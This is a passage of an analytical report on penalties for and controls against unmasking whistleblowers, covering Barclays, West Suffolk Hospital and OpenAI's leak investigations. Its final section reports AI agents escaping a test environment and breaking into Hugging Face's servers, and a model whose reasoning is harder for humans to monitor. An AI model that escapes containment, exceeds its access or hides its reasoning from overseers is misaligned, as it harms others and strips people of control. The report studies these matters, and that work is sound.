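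The hospital's staff could have claimed under the Public Interest Disclosure Act if managers harmed them for making protected reports. Dr C, who had raised concerns under her own name, might have had such a claim. A colleague who was suspected but had reported nothing would have found it much harder to claim. By contrast, the SEC acted over HomeStreet's treatment of Executive A without having to establish that he had reported anything.

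Employers outside regulated industries still face some legal limits. Directors of UK companies owe a duty of care to the company, but the company is unlikely to sue its own chief executive on behalf of an anonymous reporter. European data protection law also restricts some methods, including the use of fingerprints. An employer may be able to avoid these restrictions with a less intrusive method, such as asking colleagues who they think wrote the letter, which can expose the reporter just as effectively.

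## Setting the penalty for an attempt

The search for the letter writer cost Staley about £1.14 million in fines and lost bonus, roughly a quarter of a year's pay, but he kept his job. Barclays paid another $15 million. The PRA and FCA both published how they calculated the fines, but it is less clear whether the sums would deter another chief executive.

### How the PRA arrived at £321,230

The PRA calculates a fine on an individual in five steps:

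1. Remove any profit the person made from the breach. The PRA found no evidence that Staley had profited, so this figure was zero.
2. Take a percentage of the person's annual income, depending on how serious the breach was. The PRA took 10% of £4,589,048.62 and rounded the result to £458,900.
3. Raise or lower the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors. The PRA left it unchanged.
4. Raise the figure if it is too low to deter the person or others. The PRA again left it unchanged.
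5. Take off a discount for early settlement. Staley settled at the first stage and got 30% off, which left £321,230.

The PRA had to use some judgement in setting the income figure, because it normally uses pay from the tax year before the breach ended, and Staley had worked at Barclays for only four months of that year. It scaled his pay and share awards up to a full twelve months. Using only four months' pay would have produced a fine about a third of the size.

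At step 3, the PRA noted that the breach came just before stricter whistleblowing rules took effect, and that Staley had cooperated no more than it normally expects. It also considered the FCA's plan to fine him for the same conduct, but did not reduce its own fine as a result.

The FCA used the same income and a similar five-step method. Its scale for individuals has five levels, from 0% to 40% of income, and it chose the second lowest, 10%. It thought the breach was more serious because of his prominence, but less serious because he had acted negligently rather than intentionally. After the same discount and some rounding, its fine was £321,200.

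The two fines totalled £642,430, or 14% of Staley's relevant income. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, they would have been £917,800 without the discount. If both regulators had used the FCA's top rate of 40%, with the same discount, he would have paid about £2.57 million.

The regulators used a formula to calculate the penalty, but they had to choose the percentage themselves, and that choice affected the result more than anything else in the calculation. Andrew Bailey, then chief executive of the FCA, cited the formula when he told MPs that the penalty was "not something that we make up as we go along".

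### Who paid

The Barclays board also cut Staley's variable pay for 2016 by £500,000. When the affair became public, Fortune (2017) had cited a BBC report that he would lose his whole £1.3 million bonus. The chairman, John McFarlane, called the £500,000 cut "very significant" in the bank's statement of 11 May 2018.

Staley's fines and £500,000 bonus cut totalled £1,142,430, about 25% of the income the regulators used to calculate the fines. His actual loss was somewhat smaller, because he would have owed income tax on the £500,000.

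The Law Gazette pointed out that the UK regulators did not fine Barclays, and American Banker reported that NYDFS did not fine Staley. Barclays, and so ultimately its shareholders, paid the $15 million NYDFS penalty. Barclays (2018) told investors that the penalty was for failings in its whistleblowing programme.

City A.M. converted the $15 million fine to £11.87 million, about ten times what Staley lost, but the bank could absorb it far more easily than he could. City A.M.'s *Barclays profits slip as bank sets aside £150m for Brexit* gives a pre-tax profit of £3.49 billion for 2018, so the fine equalled 0.34% of that, or about 30 hours' profit.

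### The reasons for leniency

The PRA put Staley's behaviour at the lower end of the scale for this kind of breach. The breach was a single incident and cost Barclays no money, and he had a clean disciplinary record. The PRA also took into account that he had not identified the authors.

The clean record is a conventional and fair reason for a lower fine. The lack of financial loss is less persuasive, because a search for a whistleblower rarely costs customers or investors money directly. Its main harm is that it deters other people from reporting wrongdoing. These searches will therefore tend to rank as minor on a scale that gives weight to financial loss.

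The failure of the search is also a weak reason for a lower fine. A successful search does more harm and may deserve a larger fine, but Staley should get little credit for a failure he did not choose.

Bailey gave the Treasury Committee a different explanation in June 2018, recorded in *The work of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2018). He said the FCA had decided that Staley's conduct was neither concealed nor sustained. He called it "negligent, stupid and grossly wrong" but said it was not dishonest, and that "if it is dishonesty, you are out".

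One MP compared Staley with Jonathan Burrows, whom the regulator had banned from the industry for life for dodging train fares. Bailey had not worked on that case, but thought the fare-dodging looked both concealed and sustained. The comparison is still awkward for the FCA, because fare-dodging shows that a person is untrustworthy but does not deter anyone from reporting wrongdoing. If people lose their careers only for dishonesty, a manager who sincerely misreads the policy will keep his job however much damage his search for a whistleblower does.

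Bailey was also generous in saying that Staley had not concealed the search, since Staley kept his second search from the board and the senior colleagues who had advised against it.

Six months after Bailey spoke, NYDFS published an account in which Staley received a much firmer warning in July 2016. The UK regulators may have known of this evidence and given it less weight. Accepting it would have made it much harder for them to call the second search a misunderstanding.

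### The critics, and what happened to Staley later

Many people thought the penalty too light. Tom Kirchmaier, a professor of governance at Copenhagen Business School, described the fine as "not much more than a very light warning" in Bloomberg's *Barclays CEO Fined About $870,000 on Whistle-Blower Incident*. Moore had predicted a fine that Staley could comfortably afford. He was probably right, since RTÉ put Staley's pay for 2018, the year of the fines, at £3.36 million.

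Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat who had served on the parliamentary commission on banking standards, went further in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2019). She said that most people, including others in the industry, had expected Staley to lose his job and be barred from working in it, and that senior bankers who had been very afraid of the Senior Managers Regime now felt relieved. Her account is second-hand, and her claim that Staley had hired private investigators does not match the regulators' accounts. But it is rare testimony about how the penalty affected other bankers, and it suggests that they became less afraid.

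Some commentators defended the penalty. A legal commentary on Mondaq argued that the facts pointed to negligence, which would not normally lead to a ban. Rebecca Aston, in *CISI responds to fining of Barclays CEO*, noted that the FCA had never before fined a sitting chief executive, and expected other bank leaders to start "dusting off their firm's whistleblowing policies". Bloomberg ranked the fine as the FCA's third largest on an individual. It was therefore severe by the standards of earlier cases, though this is partly because the FCA had seldom fined anyone so well paid.

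Staley remained chief executive until November 2021. The FCA later banned him from senior positions in finance and fined him £1,107,306.92. According to its notice of July 2025, it did so because he had recklessly approved a letter to the regulator in 2019 that contained two misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither the ban nor the fine should count as part of the penalty for the 2016 search.

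### The arithmetic of deterrence

A manager who weighs the consequences will avoid a search if the expected penalty is greater than the expected gain. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught and punished, multiplied by the size of the penalty. The gain is whatever the manager would get from silencing a critic.

The chance of punishment is the chance that a search is discovered multiplied by the chance that a discovered search is penalized, because an employer or regulator may discover a search and do nothing. If one search in five is discovered and half of those lead to a penalty, the chance of punishment is 10%.

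Nobody knows the true figure, so the percentages in this table are assumptions, while the penalties come from the Barclays case:

| Assumed chance of punishment | Expected cost of the fines (£642,430) | Fines and bonus cut (£1.14 million) | Fines, bonus cut and two years' lost pay (£11.0 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £32,000 | £57,000 | £552,000 |
| 10% | £64,000 | £114,000 | £1.10 million |
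| 25% | £161,000 | £286,000 | £2.76 million |
| 50% | £321,000 | £571,000 | £5.52 million |

The last column estimates how much pay Staley would have lost if he had also lost his post over the affair. City A.M.'s *Barclays pay pot for top execs swells to £1.6bn despite profit plunge* reports that his pay fell by 32% to £4.01 million in 2020, which implies about £5.9 million in 2019, so he earned about £9.9 million over the two years. The estimate is too high if he would have quickly found another well-paid job, and too low if he would have lost more than two years' pay.

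At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected cost of the penalty he received is £114,000, or about nine days' pay on the regulators' figure. Public embarrassment and a year under investigation would add to this, but they are hard to value in money.

The gain is even more uncertain. Suppose another chief executive, on similar pay, receives an anonymous letter that has a 5% chance of ending his job, which is worth £9.9 million to him over two years. If he thinks a search has a 50% chance of finding and silencing the writer, the search is worth about £250,000 to him. The penalty Staley received would deter him only if he put the chance of punishment above 22%. If he expected the punishment to include losing his job as well, a chance of just over 2% would be enough.

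This invented executive is more calculating than Staley seems to have been. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a search does not weigh the penalty for being caught. But a penalty can still give a careless manager a reason to check first whether the search is allowed. Checking takes one phone call to the whistleblowing office, so even an expected penalty of £57,000 should be ample. A manager who already knows the search is not allowed and wants to go ahead anyway is much harder to deter.

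### Comparing the penalties

There is little evidence on which penalties prevent these searches, because so few searches become known. Studies of crime in general tend to find that a higher chance of being caught deters people more reliably than a harsher punishment. But much of that work concerns offences such as theft and drink-driving, and executives may behave differently.

#### A fine on the person

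A personal fine falls on whoever chose to search for the whistleblower, and setting it as a percentage of income makes it matter to rich and poor alike. The fine deters very little if someone else pays it. Berkowitz describes a 2019 settlement in which Daniel Weiss, the former general counsel of an American bank, agreed not to let the bank reimburse his fine. That case was about misleading bank examiners, but any regulator that fines a manager for searching for a whistleblower should insist on the same condition.

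The Barclays evidence is mixed. Aston expected the fine to make other bank leaders take notice, while Kramer heard that they were relieved. Both could be right if executives reread their policies and concluded that a mistake would not end their careers.

#### A fine on the firm

A fine on the firm can address failures that were not any one person's fault. For example, Hamblin says Barclays' annual whistleblowing training was meant for all employees but exempted the most senior managers and the board, a failure that a fine on Staley alone would not have addressed.

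A fine on the company hardly affects the person who ordered the search. A hypothetical executive who owned 0.01% of Barclays would have borne about £1,200 of the New York fine. Such a fine can work only indirectly, by giving directors a reason to control their chief executive, and a fine equal to 30 hours' profit gives them little reason to do so. The SEC's penalty on HomeStreet had the same weakness.

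The case for fining firms is stronger when the fine depends on what they do after discovering a search for a whistleblower. Orrick reports that NYDFS acknowledged that Barclays had cooperated substantially and had already corrected some of the failings. A firm that expects credit for this has more reason to investigate its own chief executive.

#### Loss of pay

A board can withhold a bonus without proving that anyone broke a regulator's rule, so hospitals, technology companies and other employers outside finance can also use this penalty. It works best when the employer pays part of the bonus years later, because the board can still withhold that part if a search comes to light after the manager has left. For example, Barclays' *Annual Report 2022* (2023) records that Staley's unvested share awards were still suspended over the Epstein matter more than a year after he left.

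The size of the penalty depends on the board, however. The Barclays directors declared their confidence in Staley long before they decided how much to take from him, and they left him more than half of his reported bonus. Directors who admire a chief executive, or who hired him, are likely to be lenient. A minimum penalty fixed in the executive's contract, such as a full year's bonus, would make it harder for them to let him off.

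#### Loss of office

Losing the job costs someone on Staley's pay far more than any fine the regulators considered, and it removes a person whom staff may no longer trust to leave them alone. Bloomberg reported that Staley would have lost his post if he had been found to lack integrity. Bailey said there was "a very long discussion" at the FCA about how to evaluate the evidence.

A penalty this heavy is slow to impose because the person has a strong reason to fight it. Staley settled the 2016 matter about 13 months after the UK regulators opened their investigations. When the FCA decided in May 2023 to ban him over the Epstein letter and fine him £1.8 million, he took the case to a tribunal. More than two years after the FCA's decision, the tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine.

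Regulators may also avoid finding the more serious breach if dismissal is bound to follow. They would then rarely impose the severe penalty, and a 2% chance of losing £11 million deters slightly less than a 20% chance of losing £1.14 million.

#### Criminal liability

Prison is the only penalty that a rich executive's money cannot cover. The Winkler County convictions show that courts will jail people for pursuing whistleblowers, but those convictions were based on the abuse of public office.

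British law has a criminal offence for senior bankers, but it deals with decisions that cause an institution to fail, so it would not cover a search for a letter writer. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013) that the offence applies to behaviour far below the standard that could reasonably be expected and carries up to seven years in prison.

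A new offence for ordinary searches would probably lead to few convictions. Prosecutors would have to prove the manager's purpose beyond reasonable doubt, and Staley's claim that he misunderstood a phone call might well have been enough for an acquittal. Criminal law is better suited to the worst methods, such as lying to the police to get their help or threatening a suspected whistleblower, where the wrongdoing is easier to prove.

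### Would harsher penalties drive searches out of sight?

Managers who fear for their jobs may take more care to hide a search for a whistleblower. If this makes them much less likely to be caught, a harsh penalty could deter them less than a mild one.

The harsher the penalty, the more concealment must reduce the chance of punishment to cancel the added deterrence. Doubling a fine achieves nothing if managers halve their chance of punishment by hiding their attempts better. Adding dismissal to Staley's penalty would have made it nearly ten times as costly. To cancel that increase, concealment would have to cut the chance of punishment by about 90%, for example from 20% to 2%.

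Few managers could hide a search like Staley's that well. He needed help from several people in two countries, and any of them could have revealed the search. Telling fewer people would have reduced his chance of finding the writer. The objection is much stronger for a search of access logs, which one administrator can run alone.

Penalties can also discourage concealment. If a manager will lose his job whether he searches openly or secretly, he may as well search secretly. Regulators and boards should therefore penalize secret searches much more heavily than open ones. A manager who makes an honest mistake, stops when told and reports it promptly could lose a year's bonus. One who resumes after a warning, lies about having clearance or destroys the records should lose his job.

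The people who carry out a search need similar treatment, because they are usually the only witnesses. An analyst who expects the same punishment as the chief executive will keep quiet. If the analyst can report the request without penalty, each person the chief executive asks for help makes the search more likely to be exposed.

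## Changing an organisation's controls after an attempt

When Staley ordered his search in 2016, Barclays already had a whistleblowing policy, a specialist team and channels for anonymous reports. According to Barclays' *General Standard Disclosures* for 2016, it had appointed Mike Ashley as whistleblowers' champion that March, three months before the first letter arrived. KYC360 reports that the bank had also twice given NYDFS assurances about its whistleblowing systems. The controls were formally in place and worked for most staff, but they did not stop the chief executive from ordering the search.

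### What was missing at Barclays

NYDFS found a gap in the procedures for reports that accused top management and were sent directly to an executive or director, as the "John Q. Public" letter was. The general rule was to forward such letters to the whistleblowing office, but the procedures did not explain what a director should do with a letter about the chief executive. Useful procedures would specify who, if anyone, tells the chief executive about the letter and who takes over the decisions he would normally make.

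NYDFS called it "concerning" that Barclays exempted directors and the most senior managers from its annual whistleblowing training, because they were likely to make the important decisions. Exempting senior managers, who are employees, also contradicts the bank's statement in its published disclosures for 2016 that "every employee" received the training.

Training might not have stopped Staley, since the heads of compliance and legal had explained the problem to him in person. It would have been more useful to the people around him. Directors who had practised handling a letter about the chief executive might have told him to stay away from it.

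Mixed messages about anonymity were harder to correct, because employees who hear their boss dismiss anonymous letters will probably trust that more than a training course. Besides the executive who had dismissed unsigned complaints, others at the top also had doubts. The New York order, which Hamblin quotes, refers to "a few influential members" of the top echelon who had not fully accepted the importance of anonymity. NYDFS criticised the board and senior managers for not communicating the policy's aims clearly.

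### What Barclays had to disclose each year

In May 2018 the UK regulators imposed special reporting requirements on the bank for 2018, 2019 and 2020. Barclays formally applied for them after discussions with the PRA. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Imposition of New Requirements Pursuant to Section 55M(5)* (2018), it had to disclose by 31 March of the following year:

- each time the group had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and how it had followed its own policy in doing so
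- each whistleblowing case against a director or senior manager, including that person's name, the steps taken, who oversaw the investigation and the outcome
- each claim that the group had retaliated against a whistleblower, and how it had investigated the claim.

The bank also had to attach the whistleblowing office's own records of each case, which makes it harder to give a more favourable account later. For example, Group Compliance recorded no concerns after its call with Staley in July 2016. A regulator who saw such a brief note might have asked what was said on the call.

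The duty to disclose attempts included failed searches. It also used the FCA's definition of a whistleblower, which by then extended beyond employees, so Barclays could not leave out a search because the writer claimed to be a shareholder. But the bank could disclose only the attempts known to the people who compiled the disclosures. The whistleblowing office would have known about Staley's June 2016 instruction, which it had helped to stop, but not about his search in July.

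The list of cases against senior people partly fills this gap. The letter criticised Staley's part in a hiring decision, so it would have appeared on the list even if nobody knew about the search. The PRA could then have asked whether he had played any part in handling it. The list also makes it harder for a firm to quietly close a case against someone powerful.

A retaliation claim can reveal that an employer secretly identified a whistleblower, because the first sign of the search may be a complaint from someone who has lost her job. Barclays had to disclose such claims even if it rejected them. This requirement does not help a whistleblower who never connects her dismissal with her report.

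All three disclosures would come too late to interrupt a search, though they might deter or expose one. Barclays could have waited almost 15 months to disclose a search it made in January 2018, whereas Staley's search lasted only a few weeks.

### The personal attestation

Barclays also had to send the PRA an attestation, a signed statement by a named person that certain controls were in place and working. The statement had to confirm that the disclosures were complete and that directors and senior managers had finished their whistleblowing training, including on how to recognise a report. It also had to confirm that the bank had complied with the PRA's whistleblowing rule. If the bank had not complied, it had to list every deficiency and explain how it would fix each one.

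The whistleblowers' champion normally signed. Signing in person gives the champion a good reason to ask the security team and the chief executive's office whether they have tried to identify a whistleblower, instead of relying on the whistleblowing office's figures. The option to list deficiencies is also sensible, because a signatory who can only certify that there are none has a reason not to look for them.

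The attestation had two weaknesses. If the champion was absent, the group head of compliance or an executive director could sign, and the wording did not exclude the chief executive. The training clause covered only directors and people in senior posts under the regulators' regime. That would not normally include a chief of staff, although Staley's chief of staff was one of the few people who could have questioned the July search.

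The requirements ended after the third report. They did not oblige Barclays to publish the figures, so staff could not see whether the bank was still trying to identify anonymous whistleblowers.

### The reviews and the security team

In spring 2017, a year before these requirements, Barclays commissioned two outside reviews. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte compared the bank's whistleblowing arrangements with those of other firms. It concluded that Barclays had detailed policies and controls but recommended improvements. The law firm Clifford Chance examined how the security team ran investigations and dealt with law enforcement.

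Clifford Chance's review dealt more directly with what had gone wrong, because it examined the security team, which had accepted Staley's word that he had clearance. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the recommendations covered the team's policies, its dealings with other departments and outsiders, how it managed cases, and its training. The bank also changed who oversaw the team, though the PRA did not describe the new arrangement.

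A new policy may achieve little if the head of security still reports to someone who can order a search. A better control is a case system that blocks any tracing request until the whistleblowing office approves it in writing. An analyst can then refuse a chief executive's request by pointing to the system's rules, which is easier than telling the executive he is wrong.

The PRA was cautious about the reforms. It noted that it can take time to see how new procedures work in practice, which was one of its reasons for requiring three years of reports.

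### What New York required

According to Orrick, Barclays had introduced new procedures before the New York settlement of December 2018 to recognise reports that arrive outside the official channels, avoid passing a report to the person it accuses, and preserve anonymity. Keeping the report from the person it accused would have made the most difference in 2016, when Staley had a copy of the letter within two days after it reached the board.

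NYDFS also required a written plan to improve the programme and a report covering all whistleblowing complaints since January 2017, any attempts to identify whistleblowers, and any retaliation. Berkowitz says the order also required whistleblowing training for every board member and two further years of reports. NYDFS therefore received information about 2017, which the UK disclosures did not cover, and about complaints against junior staff. It could also check whether the bank had wrongly treated any complaints as unimportant.

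On 7 January 2019, less than three weeks after the settlement, NYDFS issued whistleblowing guidance to every institution it regulates. Orrick InfoBytes' *NYDFS issues whistleblowing program guidance and best practices* (2019) lists ten elements of a good programme. Several respond to what had happened at Barclays, including strong protection for anonymity, procedures for conflicts of interest, board oversight, and support from senior leaders.

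The guidance defines a whistleblower broadly enough to include customers and shareholders, according to Mayer Brown. Someone in Staley's position could no longer argue that a shareholder's letter fell outside the programme. Under the guidance, firms should also train managers to notice concerns that staff raise in a performance review or an informal conversation.

Firms may depart from the safeguards only for specific, objective reasons, which they must document, and only with the involvement of senior compliance and legal managers. Staley's July search would have failed this test because he recorded no reasons and kept both departments out of it. But involvement doesn't require consent, so a chief executive could hear the two departments' objections and go ahead anyway. A firm that adopts the guidance should give one of them a veto, and access to an independent director in case the chief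 executive ignores the veto.

Mayer Brown also points out that the guidance is not based on a whistleblowing statute, and that it is unclear what law a company would break by running a poor programme. Mayer Brown still expected NYDFS to look at these programmes in its examinations. A small mortgage lender that has never had a whistleblower may therefore pay attention mainly because an examiner might ask about its programme.

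### What changed at West Suffolk

NHS England's review of West Suffolk Hospital found some of the same faults. Managers there did not treat Dr C's confidential email to the chair as a whistleblowing report, partly because she had not used the official term, "speaking up". As at Barclays, the email soon reached someone she had criticised in it, and managers kept poor records of important conversations. Outram, who wrote the review, was especially critical of the poor records because hospitals routinely tell clinicians that "if it is not written down it did not happen".

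Her main advice to NHS leaders was to ask why someone had written anonymously before asking who had done it. An unsigned letter may mean that staff do not trust the ordinary channels, and finding its author will not fix those channels. She also wanted hospitals to keep reports separate from disciplinary cases and to be very slow to question a reporter's motives.

Another lesson concerned the hospital's Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, a member of staff specially trained to help colleagues raise concerns. The guardian knew the policy well, but neither the doctors nor the board members consulted him. Under national guidance from May 2018, boards were already meant to inform the guardian, the national NHS body and the care regulator about concerns involving a board member. Like Barclays, which already had the right office, the hospital had suitable arrangements in place, but its leaders bypassed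 both the guardian and the guidance.

Outram addressed her formal recommendations to outside bodies. She asked the national NHS whistleblowing team to keep formal records of its meetings with hospitals about possible reports. She also made a recommendation for the service that had advised West Suffolk on doctors' performance. When an employer mentions that a doctor may have raised concerns, the service should remind the employer that national policy protects the doctor from discipline for doing so. This reminder could help in a case like Dr C's, because employers often seek such advice before starting a disciplinary process. But it depends on the employer giving an accurate account, which West Suffolk's managers had failed to do.

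The hospital made the guardian more visible and easier to reach, and accepted that it should keep reports separate from discipline. It had already given non-executive directors a larger role in overseeing disciplinary cases after Dr C and a colleague complained to the board. Outram commended the hospital's work to rebuild confidence, but she was reviewing events from two or more years earlier and did not set out to test whether staff now felt safer.

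The two organisations also faced very different outside pressure. Barclays had to account to regulators for every new attempt, and a named person had to sign the account. Outram could only advise the hospital, so change there depended largely on its new leaders. They had good reason to avoid another scandal, but their successors may not remember this one.

### Did reporting recover?

Barclays' published figures show a steep fall in whistleblowing cases. For 2016, the bank counted more than 500 concerns that employees raised through its whistleblowing process. In its 2022 annual report, it counted 134 new whistleblowing cases in 2021 and 52 in 2022, a drop of 61%.

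The figure for 2016 may not be comparable with the later ones. Barclays' *Raising Concerns (including Whistleblowing)* describes how one team sorts all incoming concerns and passes only some to the whistleblowing team, so a concern that counted as whistleblowing in 2016 might now go to another department. The fall between 2021 and 2022 is harder to explain this way. Barclays attributed it to several factors, including the pandemic, but 2021 was also a pandemic year.

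Whistleblowing reports in the rest of the sector did not fall by a comparable amount in the years before. The FCA's *Information on whistleblowing reports for 2019 to 2021* (2022) records 1,179 reports to the regulator in 2019, 1,075 in 2020 and 1,025 in 2021, a decline of 13%. However, these figures cover only reports to the FCA, and people who distrust their employer may be more likely to report to the regulator.

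In 2022, six years after the search, a quarter of the cases that Barclays opened (13 of 52) were about retaliation. That share could be a sign of a continuing problem, but people may also complain about retaliation more readily when they expect someone to listen. Barclays did not substantiate any of the retaliation cases it closed that year, which could mean that managers behaved well or that retaliation is difficult to prove.

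Staff surveys are not much clearer evidence of the search's effect. In 2022, 83% of Barclays staff who answered its survey said it was safe to speak up, but without the same figure for 2015 and 2017, nobody can tell how the search affected it. General morale is a poor substitute, because employees can enjoy working at a bank and still think it unwise to complain about the chief executive. Barclays reported that staff engagement rose by three percentage points to 78% in 2017, the year the search became public.

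The Financial Services Culture Board, then called the Banking Standards Board, found that scores on speaking up across the industry were stable in 2018, the year of Staley's fine. More than a quarter of bank staff in its survey feared negative consequences if they raised concerns. The stable scores suggest that the case did little to frighten or reassure bank staff in general, though the average could hide a change at Barclays.

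West Suffolk shows that averages can be badly misleading. A regional NHS director told Outram that the hospital's staff survey was one of the best in the country. After visits in December 2017, inspectors praised staff for reporting incidents appropriately, but the anaesthetist had injected himself the month before and nobody formally reported it until the following March.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the reforms worked at either organisation. Researchers do not seem to have measured reporting before and after a known search for a whistleblower and compared it with reporting at similar employers. The closest research concerns internal reporting in general. NYU's *Strong Whistleblower Protections Reflect a Positive Compliance Culture* describes an article's argument that companies whose staff use internal reporting more have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Early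 reports may let managers fix problems more cheaply, but well-run companies may simply have more reports and fewer lawsuits.

### Why a rise or fall is ambiguous

The number of reports depends on how much wrongdoing staff see and on how willing they are to report it. An employer usually knows only the number of reports. In this invented example, an organisation starts with 200 incidents a year:

| What happens | Incidents | Share reported | Reports | Unreported incidents |
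|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| Wrongdoing falls and trust grows | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Staff become afraid | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Trust grows | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Wrongdoing spreads | 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |

The best and second-worst outcomes both produce 60 reports, so a board that sees reports fall from 80 to 60 could mistake a chilling effect for an improvement.

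A fall in tribunal claims is also hard to interpret. Financial News' *Whistleblowing cases plunge in pandemic as workers ‘lack faith in the system’* (2021) found that whistleblowing claims by staff at UK-based banks almost halved in 2020, and attributed this to a loss of trust. The fall could also mean that fewer banks mistreated whistleblowers, or that people working from home saw less wrongdoing.

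Outcomes are also ambiguous, and they take time. By May 2022 the FCA had taken significant action on 59 of the reports it received in 2019 but on only seven of those from 2021. Many of the newer cases were probably still unresolved. Comparisons of the years before and after a reform should therefore allow each year's reports the same amount of time to be resolved.

### Better measures

An employer can estimate how often staff report the wrongdoing they see by asking them, in an anonymous survey, whether they saw any in the past year, whether they told anyone and, if not, why. An outside body should run the survey, because staff who fear a search will not trust their employer with the answers. It should report results by department where it can, since a problem among 30 anaesthetists will hardly affect a hospital's average. But if a department has only four people, publishing its results could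 identify them.

The employer can also track what happens to people who report under their own names. Someone independent of their managers could compare their pay, promotions and departures over the next two years with those of similar colleagues. This would reveal gradual retaliation that is not obvious from any single decision. The comparison cannot cover reporters who remain anonymous, and the employer needs to protect the list of names carefully.

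To detect unmasking attempts, auditors could check the security team's work instead of relying on what it declares. They could sample the team's requests for access logs, video and outside help, and check that each had written approval. Barclays' disclosures to the PRA depended on someone knowing that an attempt had happened, whereas an audit could find attempts that nobody had reported.

The most direct way to check the controls is to test them. The whistleblowers' champion could have an unsigned letter about a senior executive delivered to a director, and see whether it reaches the whistleblowing office without the executive getting a copy. In another test, a senior manager could ask the security team to find out who wrote a letter, claiming to have clearance, and the champion could see whether anyone checks the claim. The champion should tell the team soon afterwards that it was a test,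 because staff might become afraid to report if they heard that a real search was under way.

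## How AI companies trace the sources of disclosures

Most public information about how AI companies trace disclosures concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The published accounts describe leak investigations. None clearly shows a company trying to unmask someone who had anonymously reported a danger, although OpenAI's search for the source of an article about its Astra model comes close. There may be other cases, since outsiders seldom learn of internal searches.

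### Software that suggests suspects

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to find people who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives it the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. It can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. It finds files and Slack channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone.

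Staley's second search at Barclays took more than three weeks and needed several people's help. With a tool like OpenAI's, one member of the security team could get a list of suspects without help, probably within minutes. Much of the work needed to build such a tool also serves other purposes. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that lets employees search the company's Slack messages and documents for ordinary work, and that a similar design could support leak investigations.

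Cheaper searches for leakers can harm more innocent people even if they are no less accurate, because a company can search after every leak instead of choosing which ones to investigate. In a hypothetical case, 50 articles a year contain inside information, and the tool's leading suspect is the real source 60% of the time. If the company searches after every article, it will wrongly suspect someone 20 times a year. If searches were slow and expensive and it made only two a year with the same accuracy, it would wrongly suspect about one person.

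Like the records check at West Suffolk Hospital, a list of people who could open a file does not show who passed on its contents, and it leaves out anyone who heard about them in a meeting. A list of 1,000 employees is of little use for finding the source, but if only 20 can open the file, each is already a serious suspect.

OpenAI's lists of possible sources for a disclosure have probably become shorter. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that anyone with access to the company's code could once see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. These restrictions are a sensible protection against spies, but they also make it harder to report a danger anonymously, whether or not anyone intended that.

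### The search for the source of the Astra article

On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about Astra, then a new OpenAI model. Astra reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to humans. Developers read these steps partly to check whether a model is planning something harmful, so the design was a safety concern as well as a commercial secret.

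OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That month the security team called in three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

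OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person who told Bloomberg that the three had given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

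OpenAI has said little more about what the three fired safety researchers did. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public post, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

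### The researchers' replies

In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied telling The Information about their concerns over monitoring Astra, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

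Each of them also described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Wang, a programme manager, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had needed that access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, but they had not done so. In her account, she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.
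- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

These accounts are hard to explain by a single leak to a journalist. OpenAI may have started by looking for the article's source and then found other conduct it objected to. Many investigations widen this way, and as a result people can lose their jobs in a search for a disclosure they had nothing to do with. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being the source.

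The phones seem to have provided little direct evidence. According to a letter from members of Congress, OpenAI found that the researchers had disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt. Someone passing on secrets has a reason to use this setting, but so does anyone who values privacy, and it doesn't reveal what the deleted messages said. The company may have stronger unpublished evidence, such as documents or other people's accounts.

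### Was it an unmasking attempt?

Nobody has publicly identified the source of the Astra article, so it is not known whether they meant to report a danger. They may have wanted to warn people about a model that was harder to monitor, or they may have been indiscreet about an impressive piece of engineering.

Some evidence supports the first possibility. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), points out that OpenAI's documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor. The concern in the article was therefore at least partly correct. If the source meant to raise that concern, OpenAI was looking for a whistleblower, even if its security team thought only about trade secrets.

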